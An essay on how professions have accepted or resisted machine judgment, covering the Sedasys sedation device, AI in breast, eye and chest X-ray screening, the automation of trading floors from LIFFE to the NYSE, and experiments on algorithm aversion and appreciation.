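In 2007 the company ran a randomised trial with 1,000 patients at eight sites. Among colonoscopy patients, 5% of those on Sedasys had a spell of low oxygen, compared with 15% of those who had the usual drugs. The Sedasys group also recovered faster, in 2.7 minutes on average instead of 6.3. But 12 of the 496 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of the 504 others.

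An FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in May 2009 to recommend approval with conditions, but the agency refused, and the company disclosed the decision in April 2010. The FDA was mainly worried about unintended deep sedation, which nurses without anaesthesia training might not be able to handle. No one had tested whether the company's training programme would prepare them. The American Society of Anesthesiologists, which had raised objections before the panel, supported the refusal, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* (Becker's ASC).

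The trial had compared Sedasys with nurses giving older drugs, not with anaesthesiologists giving propofol. After the refusal, the FDA asked for data with anaesthesiologists in the control group, and the company objected that the agency had never mentioned this (Becker's ASC, *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*). Without that comparison, no one can say whether the machine matched the professionals it was meant to replace. Propofol sedation therefore doesn't strictly qualify as a defended function, although people often cite Sedasys as the classic example of a profession blocking a machine.

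The company appealed, and the FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013, but only for bowel and upper-digestive examinations in healthy or nearly healthy adults. A trained team member had to manage the sedation and do nothing else, and an anaesthesia professional had to be on site and ready to help.

The FDA also offered a way to lift that last restriction. The company would follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue one. Two rescues would keep the restriction in place. The FDA avoided the circular problem that aviation regulators face with lone pilots by letting the machine do the work with the human backup down the hall.

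Hospitals began using Sedasys, a sedation machine, in the autumn of 2014. *Sedation device could replace doctors* (Americus Times-Recorder, 2015) describes its use at a hospital in Toledo, Ohio. The machine paused the drug at the slightest dip in oxygen, while a nurse kept telling the drowsy patient to take a deep breath. Patients were ready to leave 15 minutes after the procedure, and the hospital thought it could add two or three procedures to the 15 it did in each room each day. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per use, while an anaesthesiologist could cost up to $2,000. But only four American hospitals were using it in May 2015, and its maker withdrew it in March 2016.

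### Who stopped Sedasys

Anaesthesiologists had lobbied against Sedasys for years, and American insurers and patients were paying them around $1.1 billion a year for colonoscopy sedation. But in a KevinMD (2013) article, one anaesthesiologist called colleagues extremely shortsighted for thinking they had to provide all sedation personally. By 2014 their society had issued guidelines for using the machine but had not endorsed it.

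The anaesthesiologists' cooperation mattered inside each hospital. *Automation and Anesthesia* (Ready, 2015) describes how Virginia Mason, a Seattle hospital, adopted the machine when it could not find enough anaesthesiologists to meet demand. Otto Lin, who oversaw quality at its digestive unit, said that the anaesthesiologists didn't feel threatened. He doubted that the hospital could have brought in the machine against their wishes.

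The payment rules gave most hospitals little reason to risk that fight. Virginia Mason paid the manufacturer about $50 per case and did not bill patients for it, whereas insurers and patients paid the fee when a hospital used an anaesthesiologist. Sedasys therefore saved insurers and patients money, but the hospital gained only if faster recovery let it treat more people. *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny* (Ready, 2016) quotes an editorial noting that anaesthesia was profitable for some of the doctors who perform colonoscopies as well as for anaesthesiologists.

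Limits on its use also hurt Sedasys. A clinic that still had to keep an anaesthesia professional on site saved less by keeping that person out of the room. The machine could also provide only moderate sedation, and many doctors and patients wanted something deeper. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, warned before the launch that it might even raise costs. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* attributes the machine's failure to its limit of moderate sedation, its inability to raise the dose, and a dosing schedule too slow for quick examinations.

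Two other explanations are weaker. Ethicon, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made Sedasys, recalled it in 2015 because some disinfectants damaged the plastic of its control unit. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* dates the start of the recall to 13 May. By then the machine had been on sale for seven months and had reached only four hospitals. The rollout was deliberately cautious, but the recall can't explain why so few hospitals had signed up. Johnson & Johnson was also restructuring its medical device business and cutting about 3,000 jobs, according to Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. That probably explains the timing of the withdrawal, since a company looking for savings tends to drop products that aren't selling.

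The trial gave some support to the anaesthesiologists' safety argument, but the argument was weaker as a reason to put an anaesthesiologist in the room with every healthy patient. In a study of more than 3 million colonoscopies, described in Ready's 2016 article, patients who had anaesthesia services had 13% more complications within 30 days. The study did not assign patients at random, so the sedation may not have caused the difference. One possible reason is that doctors work faster and more aggressively on a patient who can't feel pain.

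Profit and permission were linked in the failure of Sedasys, which complicates multiplying the three probabilities. A forecaster who predicted FDA approval would have been right, but the conditions of approval made the machine less worthwhile. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) counted 15 million Americans as candidates for the procedures, but almost none of them encountered the machine. For a machine that needs a licence, a forecaster should therefore ask what terms the regulator is likely to set, and then whether anyone would buy it on those terms.

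### Mammograms, eyes and chest X-rays

Computer-aided mammography, by contrast, was widely adopted but had poor results. The FDA approved the first system in 1998. After a radiologist read the mammogram, the software marked spots that deserved another look. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid extra for this from the early 2000s, and soon most American clinics used it.

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported that clinics that adopted computer-aided detection software for mammograms called back more healthy women and did about 20% more biopsies, with no clear improvement in finding cancer. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 500,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it.

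This result is less surprising given how rare cancer is. About five in every 1,000 women screened have a cancer that the radiologist could find. If the software puts one false mark on each examination (an invented figure), a radiologist sees 1,000 false marks for every five cancers and soon learns to dismiss them. Doctors ignored MYCIN, which did well in its test, but widely adopted this software, which did badly. Convenience and payment seem to have mattered more than accuracy in both cases.

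Newer systems learn from large collections of images and make far fewer false marks. The best evidence about them comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. Radiologists could also see the software's marks.

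The AI group's radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that finding them did not help the women. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. The final results, which *The Lancet* published in January 2026, covered cancers that appeared between screening rounds, a sign that the radiologists had missed something. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI was no worse, and it did show that.

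MASAI, a trial of AI-supported breast screening, had one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms, roughly as Airbus wants one pilot instead of two at the controls during cruise. Screening programmes could test this on real patients because a missed cancer usually harms one woman, and doctors learn of it within a couple of years. Airlines could not run such a trial. MASAI gives no direct evidence about removing the remaining radiologist.

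Eye screening has already reached level 4. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, so patients need regular checks. In 2018 the FDA approved IDx-DR, which reads photographs of the retina in an ordinary clinic and reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist. No doctor interprets the images. In a trial of 900 patients, it caught 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the rest.

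The company that makes IDx-DR accepts liability for its errors, which removes one of the reasons for a doctor to sign off on the result. Eye doctors also had little to lose, because many diabetic patients were not getting their eyes checked, and those who tested positive became new patients. Adoption was still slow. One study of insurance claims found only about 15,000 uses from 2021 to mid-2023 in the United States, which has more than 35 million diabetics. A clinic must buy a camera, train someone to use it and find time to take the pictures, so even a machine authorized to work alone can run into the same practical obstacles as MYCIN.

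In 2022, European regulators allowed software called ChestLink to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Developers can make such software stricter about which films it clears, so that it misses fewer abnormal films but also clears fewer normal ones. In a 2023 study, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested autonomous reporting on X-rays from 1,529 Danish hospital patients. The software flagged 99.1% of abnormal films, while the radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3%. At that setting, it could have cleared 28% of the normal films. Most of the films were abnormal, so this would have spared radiologists only 7.8% of the total. The share would be higher where most patients are healthy.

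In 2026, radiologists delegate parts of reading a scan much more readily than the whole reading. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) lists systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours, flag findings a doctor might miss and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and some that draft a preliminary interpretation. Measuring is level 1 and drafting is level 2, provided the radiologist really reconsiders the draft. Sorting the queue may be the most fully delegated of these tasks, since a radiologist working through a list has little reason to ask which scans the software moved down.

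### How to train a radiologist

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but the profession now argues about how to train them. Wu worries about "never-skilling", in which trainees who have AI from the start never develop certain skills. An experienced radiologist has seen thousands of normal scans and can notice when something looks wrong. A trainee who sees the software's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. Wu argues that doctors can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to recognise the machine's mistakes.

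Wu's remedy is for trainees to read a scan alone before they see the AI's assessment, compare the two, and study cases where the software was wrong. AI could also help with teaching by finding patterns in each trainee's mistakes across thousands of scans, which no supervisor could do.

Having radiologists read scans before they see the software's output takes time, which hospitals hope to save by buying the software. If Bauer's estimate of how many cases radiologists must work through themselves to keep their skill is roughly right, a hospital cannot both keep its radiologists fully skilled and save much of their time. Hospitals will be tempted to have trainees work without the software for a few months and treat that as enough.

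Experienced doctors may lose skills too. A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland looked at doctors who had begun using AI to spot polyps (growths that can turn into cancer). In procedures without AI, they found at least one precancerous polyp in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not randomise anyone, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the drop.

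Losing a skill does not always do harm. Wu acknowledges that radiologists let some older X-ray skills fade when CT and MRI scanners arrived, and few patients are worse off for it. Air navigators also lost the skill of navigating by the stars, and flying did not become more dangerous. Whether independent reading should be allowed to fade too depends on whether, and for how long, a radiologist's own judgment still catches the software's errors. The MASAI trial suggests that one radiologist working with AI could still get excellent results. But those radiologists had learned to read mammograms without AI, so the trial doesn't show how well the next generation will do.

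## Algorithmic trading and the trader's remaining decisions

Machines have taken over most of the work people did on the floors of stock and futures exchanges, often after electronic rivals had begun to take the floor's customers. A hospital, by contrast, could ignore a diagnostic program for years without losing patients to a rival that used it.

### What people did on the floor

In the 1980s, if a pension fund wanted to buy 100,000 shares in a company, its broker might pass the order to a floor broker at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), who walked to the post where that stock traded. There a specialist, the dealer in charge of the stock, quoted a price at which he would buy and a slightly higher one at which he would sell. He also matched other people's orders. On futures exchanges, which had no specialists, traders stood in a pit and shouted or signalled prices to each other, a method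 known as open outcry. "Locals", who traded with their own money, took the other side of many deals.

A floor broker with a large order to buy had to choose when to buy and whom to tell. If other traders learned about the order, some would buy first and others would raise their prices. Angel, Harris and Spatt explain in *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* (2010) that floor brokers revealed large orders only to people they trusted. Clients suspected that some brokers gave orders away by their facial expressions and that others tipped off friends.

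The dealer had to judge who was on the other side. Most customers trade for ordinary reasons, such as needing cash, but a few know something that will soon move the price, and the dealer loses money to them. In a simple model, the dealer breaks even when

half the gap between the two prices = q × L

where q is the share of customers with such knowledge and L is how far the price then moves. If 5% of customers know something worth 20 cents a share (invented figures), the dealer has to buy 1 cent below the fair price and sell 1 cent above it. A dealer who could recognise half of those customers and turn them away could offer everyone else a gap about half as wide.

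### The order in which machines took over

Computers first carried orders to the trading floor, where people still made the trades. Then they took over matching buyers with sellers. An electronic exchange keeps a list of everyone's orders and pairs the highest offer to buy with the lowest offer to sell, usually filling the earliest order first when prices are equal.

Programs then took over market making. They post buy and sell prices and revise them whenever related prices change. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, high-frequency traders, who do this and similar work, accounted for about half of US share trades by 2009 and completed them in a few thousandths of a second. A person can't compete at that speed, even with great skill at reading other traders.

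Machines also took over the floor broker's job of splitting large orders. If 30% of a stock's trading usually happens before 11:00, 22% from 11:00 to 1:00, 23% from 1:00 to 3:00 and 25% in the last hour, an algorithm buying the same 100,000 shares divides them in those proportions, so it plans to buy 30,000 before 11:00. If its orders average 200 shares, it sends 500 over the day without anyone approving them, including 150 in the first 90 minutes, or one every 36 seconds. It varies their size and timing so that nobody notices the pattern.

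The fund can then compare what it paid with the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average that everyone paid that day:

VWAP = total money traded ÷ total shares traded

If the VWAP was $40.00 and the fund paid $40.01 on average, the algorithm cost it $1,000 by this measure. But if the price was $39.90 when the manager decided to buy, the fund paid $11,000 more than it would have at that price. Measuring against the price at the time of the decision is called implementation shortfall. This measure favours buying faster, because buying slowly gives the price more time to move away, but faster buying also pushes the price up more. Someone at the fund has to choose between these two measures before the algorithm starts. Coalition Greenwich (2021) lists implementation shortfall and VWAP among the three most popular kinds of trading algorithm in 2020.

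Finding signals (patterns that predict prices) doesn't fit neatly into this order. In the 1980s brokers were already using computers to spot price differences between markets, but people still do part of the research into what a company is worth.

Angel and colleagues conclude that automation made trading much cheaper for investors. Knight Capital, an electronic trading firm, commissioned their paper. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) similarly concludes that algorithms have improved markets in normal conditions, but adds that some kinds may make periods of stress worse.

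### London loses the Bund

The clearest case of a trading floor losing to an electronic exchange involves the Bund future, a contract to buy or sell German government bonds at a fixed price on a later date. The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) launched one in 1988 that traded in a pit. In 1990 a new Frankfurt exchange, the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), launched an almost identical contract that traded only on screens.

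Traders prefer to trade where others already do, because they can deal there quickly without moving the price. DTB's contract struggled until July 1991, when the German banks behind the exchange agreed to keep quoting prices for it. Cantillon and Yin (2010), in *Competition between Exchanges*, report that its market share climbed to almost 20% that month. It later settled at around 30% for years.

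Screen trading was cheaper, since a pit needed floor brokers, clerks and runners. But Cantillon and Yin note that open outcry was better at the time for complicated trades and in volatile markets. LIFFE's members took comfort from this advantage and from the years in which DTB had failed to overtake them.

In 1997 DTB began placing terminals in London, New York and Chicago, free of charge and with lower fees. That July, LIFFE's board met to choose its technology. Hodson (1999), who attended as chief executive, recalls in *The Impact of New Technology on the Markets* that the elected members split 10 to 10, and that he and two outside directors carried the vote for electronic trading. But the board announced the same month that open outcry would remain the main system for the foreseeable future.

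LIFFE's share of Bund trading fell from about 70% that summer to 39% by the end of February 1998. In June, traders held a minute's silence when one of the last big Bund contracts expired (Callaway, 1998, *Futures traders silenced by German rival*). Four days later, 98% of voting members backed electronic trading. On a typical day in July, LIFFE traded 8,000 contracts and Frankfurt traded 238,000, according to Hulse (1998), in *The end of Liffe as we know it*.

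Some floor traders still resisted when LIFFE moved to close its last futures pits. The Independent's *Outcry among Liffe traders as Stir pits close* reports their protest that the case for going fully electronic was unproven. They had a point about short-term interest-rate contracts, which were harder to trade on screens, but the last pit closed in November 2000.

The members who owned LIFFE had helped to end its floor trading by taking business to DTB in Frankfurt. Hodson writes that, once real profits were involved, they had "no loyalty whatsoever" to their exchange. He thinks the spread of DTB's terminals abroad was decisive. Cantillon and Yin are more doubtful, because rules that opened DTB to foreign members did little to increase its membership. They give more weight to the German banks' early support and to DTB's success in attracting firms that had belonged to neither exchange. The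 two accounts may be compatible, because DTB's existing members could have moved much of their trading there without changing its membership figures.

### New York and Chicago

The NYSE's floor had more protection because brokers could not accept a price worse than the one quoted there, even if trading on the floor took much longer. An order sent from another exchange could wait while a specialist decided what to do with it. This made it hard for electronic systems to attract business in NYSE stocks.

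The SEC gradually removed the advantage. In 1997 it changed how dealers had to handle and display customers' orders. By 2001 prices moved in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which narrowed the spread that dealers earned. Regulation NMS, adopted in 2005, let brokers ignore quotes from any market that could not respond within a second. NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 80% in January 2003 to 25.8% in December 2009.

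NYSE managers had also seen that the floor couldn't keep up. Markets Media quotes an insider who recalled that no clerk could type 20 strokes a second. At the end of 2006 the exchange introduced its Hybrid Market, which let many more orders trade automatically. Specialists joked that the name stood for "Have Your Bags Ready In December", according to WatersTechnology's *'Hybrid Market' Spurs Specialists' Layoffs*.

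Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, found that the New York Stock Exchange's Hybrid system cut the time to complete an order from 10 seconds to less than one. It also widened the gap between buying and selling prices because dealers lost more to better-informed traders, as the formula for dealers' prices would predict. The specialists had therefore been doing something useful that the new system did less well, but this did not protect their role.

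Chicago's exchanges kept their trading pits after LIFFE's defeat in London. In January 2003 the Chicago Board of Trade ended its joint venture with Eurex (formerly DTB) and chose the electronic system that LIFFE had built after that defeat. The same day, Eurex announced plans for its own American exchange (Euromoney, *Chicago exchanges stand tall once more*). Its challenge mostly failed, but analysts credited it with pushing both big Chicago exchanges further towards electronic trading. In the summer of 2015 their successor, CME Group, closed nearly all its futures pits (Morrison, 2015). Options pits lasted longer, but the pandemic sped up their closure.

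### Two failures

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. A few shares briefly traded for a penny. The joint investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission focused on one fund manager that was selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The manager's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. As traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose and the algorithm sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. The same manager had once spread a similar sale over more than five hours, using human traders as well as algorithms that took price into account.

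CME, which ran the futures market, disputed this account in a reply copied by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). It pointed out that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million contracts and that prices were already falling. The daily share is a poor measure of a sale made in 20 minutes, but other sellers clearly mattered too. In a survey the following month, over 80% of US retail advisers mainly blamed computers and high-frequency trading. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the three days before.

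Futures prices stopped falling after CME's system automatically paused trading for five seconds. The pause was too short for a person to judge the situation, but it gave buyers a chance to return.

Two years later Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost control of its software. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new code on eight servers missed one. That server still held a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched it on. The old function no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

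After the market opened on 1 August 2012, the server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight needed 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 a second. Staff had received 97 automated emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing stopped trading when the account passed it. The firm relied on a person watching a screen that didn't display the limits.

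### Limits instead of trades

Regulators responded to these failures with automatic pauses in trading rather than requiring a person to approve each order. After the 2010 crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too far too quickly. Circuit breakers also halt the whole US market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. They can halt it again at 13%, and they end trading for the day at 20%.

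Other controls work inside each firm. Since 2011 the SEC has required brokers to check orders before they reach the market and to block those that look mistaken or would exceed a set limit. This rule already applied to Knight but did not prevent its loss. Many firms and exchanges also have kill switches, which cancel a firm's open orders and block new ones.

Trading is therefore mostly at level 4. People decide in advance how much a machine may lose, and another machine enforces the limit. Human sign-off has moved from individual trades to the controls, which a broker's chief executive must certify every year as meeting the rule.

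### What people still decide

In 2026 people still choose a fund's mandate, which sets what it may invest in, and its risk limits. They also negotiate many of the largest trades. A block broker remembers who might sell a million shares if asked, and can refuse to deal again with a client who lied about the size of an order. Electronic systems that hide orders do some of this work, but they can't easily persuade an owner who wasn't planning to sell.

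Dividing capital between managers and strategies is probably the most important decision people have kept. It is also hard to score. If a manager beats the market by α a year on average, and the yearly result varies around that average by σ, then the number of years needed to distinguish skill from luck with reasonable confidence is roughly

(2σ ÷ α)²

A portfolio manager with an average yearly gain of 2% and a standard deviation of 6% would need 36 years of results to demonstrate skill at the usual threshold of two standard errors. A firm can judge an execution algorithm that sends hundreds of orders a day within months. A new AI portfolio manager would be as hard to evaluate as a human one, so an investor has to decide which to trust on other grounds.

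AI has begun to change the work that precedes these decisions. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* describes three large investment firms extending AI across research and operations in the autumn of 2026. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) covers agents that help human managers by analysing investments, risks and portfolio choices. On trading itself, a deputy investment chief at the fund manager Acadian explains in *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026) how AI-driven execution works alongside human oversight. These are firms' descriptions of themselves, and funds have reason to sound both modern and careful to attract clients' money.

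A February 2025 essay in Institutional Investor argued that AI agents could in theory replace nearly every function of an asset manager, including the chief executive. Even if they could, clients would still own the money and could insist that a person answer for it. The trader's remaining decisions are not yet clear examples of defended functions, since nobody has shown that machines match people at them.

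### Why traders could not defend the floor

Floor traders had as much reason to defend their work as any profession. Hulse found salaries of £150,000 common among young traders with few qualifications, and many knew little about markets beyond pit trading. They also had a strong shared identity, with bright jackets and their own sign language. The City of London put up a bronze statue of a futures trader in October 1997, but within a year the Bund pit was almost empty.

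LIFFE's members could vote on their own exchange's technology but had no way to forbid a competitor's in Frankfurt. Anaesthesiologists were in a stronger position with Sedasys, because hospitals needed their cooperation and the regulator required one of them to be nearby. Patients could not easily get the same procedure from a rival outside those rules.

Customers could also see the difference within days by comparing fees and prices, much as lenders could see which borrowers had stopped paying. Angel and colleagues caution that the full cost of a trade is notoriously hard to measure, so these comparisons were imperfect, but they were far clearer than the results of a judge's bail decisions.

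New York's specialists came closest to having a licence, because the rules forced others to respect their quotes. While that protection lasted, they kept most of the trading in their stocks against faster machines. NYSE's share collapsed after the rule changed, but the collapse can't be attributed to the change alone, since electronic rivals were improving at the same time. Still, a forecaster in 2003 would have learned more from the SEC's plans for that rule than from asking specialists whether a computer could do their job.

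## Experiments on accepting and refusing machine judgment

Floor traders disliked electronic trading for several reasons, and the history of an exchange can't show how much each one mattered. Psychologists have run experiments that change one factor at a time to learn when people accept a machine's judgment. Their best-known results seem to conflict. Some studies found that people avoid algorithms that outperform them, while others found that people take an algorithm's advice over a person's.

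### After the algorithm makes a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people in a university laboratory to play admissions officers. Participants read the applications of former business students and guessed how well each had done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data. Before a final round with a bonus of up to $10, participants chose whether to be paid according to their own guesses or the model's. By then, some had seen 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some had seen only their own results, some had seen both, and some had seen neither.

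People who had watched the model make predictions were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not, although it predicted better than they did. Its guesses missed by 22 percentiles on average and theirs by 27, so betting on themselves cost them about 40 cents. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's results and the human's saw the model do better, yet people who saw both were still among the least likely to choose the model.

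The effect was much stronger in the admissions study than in two online studies where people ranked US states by airline passengers. The correlation between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model, calculated from the studies' test statistics, was 0.38 in the admissions study and 0.12 and 0.15 in the online studies, where 0 means no relation. People made nearly twice as much error as the model on the airline task, so a bigger advantage for the model may weaken the aversion, though the participants and the number of practice rounds also differed.

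Unrealistic expectations partly explain why people lose confidence in a model after seeing its forecasts. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it ranked 6 correctly. Losing some confidence in it was therefore reasonable. But they also expected to get 17 right themselves and got about 2. Seeing their own mistakes didn't consistently make participants less confident in themselves.

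A year later the same researchers found that letting people adjust a model's predictions reduced their reluctance to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), they told 288 people that a model's predictions of students' test scores missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of the participants who had to accept the predictions unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

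A second study, with 816 people online, tested how little control people needed over a model's predictions before they would use it. When they could not change the predictions, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. People in the 2-percentile group changed the predictions by only 1.3 percentiles on average, which hardly matters when the typical error is 17.5. They earned more than people who could not make changes because more of them used the model.

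These results suggest that a profession might accept machine decisions if it has a veto, even one it seldom uses, much as pilots accepted automatic landing when they could usually choose whether to use it. The wish for control also seems to apply to human judgment, since people in a supplementary study were more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could adjust them.

### Taking an algorithm's advice

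Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. They then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, and a chance to revise the guess. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

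Logg and colleagues asked people to estimate a man's weight, then showed them advice labeled as coming from either an algorithm or people, and let them revise their estimates. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 45% when it had the algorithm label and 30% when it had the human label, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. For someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163, that is the difference between moving to 152 and moving to 149. The man weighed 164 pounds, so moving further made people more accurate. The label had a similar effect when people forecast songs' chart positions (37% against 21%) and guessed whether one stranger would be attracted to another (38% against 26%). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

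The two sets of experiments mostly agree after accounting for what participants knew. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's were also fairly willing to use the model before they saw it make one. People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% of people bet on an algorithm over a stranger's estimate, but only 66% bet on it over their own.

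Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals who worked on US national security. Both groups estimated a man's weight and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave far less weight to advice of any kind, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, and labeling the advice as coming from an algorithm did not make them rely on it more. When the advice carried that label, they were less accurate than the public.

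The accuracy result rests on three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. The experiment is better evidence that professionals trust themselves over any adviser than that they distrust machines. If so, professionals should resist software less when it replaces a colleague's second opinion than when it replaces their own. In Sweden's MASAI trial, the software mostly replaced the second radiologist's opinion.

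The default assumption that people are generally averse to algorithms has not held up well. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which people rated answers to economic questions and showed no systematic preference for the human ones.

### Decisions people want a person to make

People's willingness to accept machine judgment also depends on the task. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) placed advertisements for advice from either a person or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of viewers clicked on the human version and 1.6% on the algorithm; for dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. Castelo and colleagues attribute the difference to how objective a task seems, meaning how far it depends on measurable facts, and they could change that impression. Boston University's *Task-Dependent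 Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes another advertisement, which claimed that quantifiable data is the best way to choose a partner. It drew more clicks than a neutral advertisement for the same algorithm.

Logg's participants preferred the algorithm's judgment of romantic attraction, but they were guessing about strangers. People who click on a dating advertisement presumably want help with their own lives, so the two findings may not conflict.

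In ten experiments published in 2019, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found that people resisted medical AI partly because they feared it would overlook what was unique about them. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. Clinicians had raised nearly the same objection to Meehl's formulas.

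Researchers have disputed how strong this resistance is, though they disagree more about emphasis than about data. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed three of the experiments, in which people compared a human with an AI on a scale where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the AI. People preferred the human when both were equally accurate, but preferred the AI when it was more accurate, with average ratings from 4.64 to 5.97. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had never said people always refuse medical AI. In their view, people see the lack of a human as a drawback that enough accuracy can outweigh.

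A newer experiment, in which US adults each judged 12 imaginary medical visits for a total of 36,000 observations, supports the idea of a trade-off. Describing the AI as at least as good as a specialist raised the chance that people chose a visit by up to 32.5%, according to University of Michigan Health's *The algorithm will see you now*. A clinician's presence raised it by 18.4%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026). Participants therefore valued a clinician's presence a good deal, but less than a large gain in accuracy.

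In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge ran five experiments with 2,699 people. They attribute resistance to medical AI partly to the belief that algorithms are black boxes and partly to people's mistaken sense that they understand how doctors decide.

Moral decisions produced the largest effects. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked about 240 people per study to rate on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to decide.

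| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike that kills children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |

People remained averse to machine decisions even when they turned out well. They rated the machines as almost incapable of feeling and less capable of thinking than humans, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap. Some of the gap came from the wording of the surgery and drone stories, which called the machine "totally lacking in emotional compassion". But when Bigman and Gray reran the drone study without that phrase, the gap shrank only slightly, to 1.03 standard deviations. People found the machine more acceptable when it only gave advice, which is roughly how courts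 use risk scores.

Participants in these studies gave up nothing by objecting. Passengers have since taken millions of rides in driverless taxis, which sometimes have to make the choices that Bigman and Gray's participants wanted to reserve for human drivers. Few riders probably consider this when they book. The aversion may matter more for parole, where the decision is public and politicians have to defend it, than for a service people buy for convenience.

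Accepting a machine's advice isn't always wise either, as Shruthi Shekar and colleagues argue in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a paper covered by PsyPost.

### Bakers, anglers and drivers

The most direct experiments on identity come from marketing. In *Man Versus Machine* (2018), Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni predicted that people who see an activity as part of who they are would refuse a machine that takes over its skilled part, because they could no longer credit themselves with the result. In three of the six studies, people chose whether to have an automated feature.

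| Product | People | Share choosing automation when identity mattered | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, after a reminder of their identity as cyclists | 338 | 66% | 78% |
| Fishing rod that hooks the fish itself | 305 | 45% | 61% |
| Bicycle, for identity or for other reasons | 406 | 57% | 80% |

The anglers are the most telling case because doubts about quality can't explain their reluctance. Participants believed the rod would catch more fish, according to Rotterdam School of Management, where the research took place. Those who identified as serious anglers were still less keen on it.

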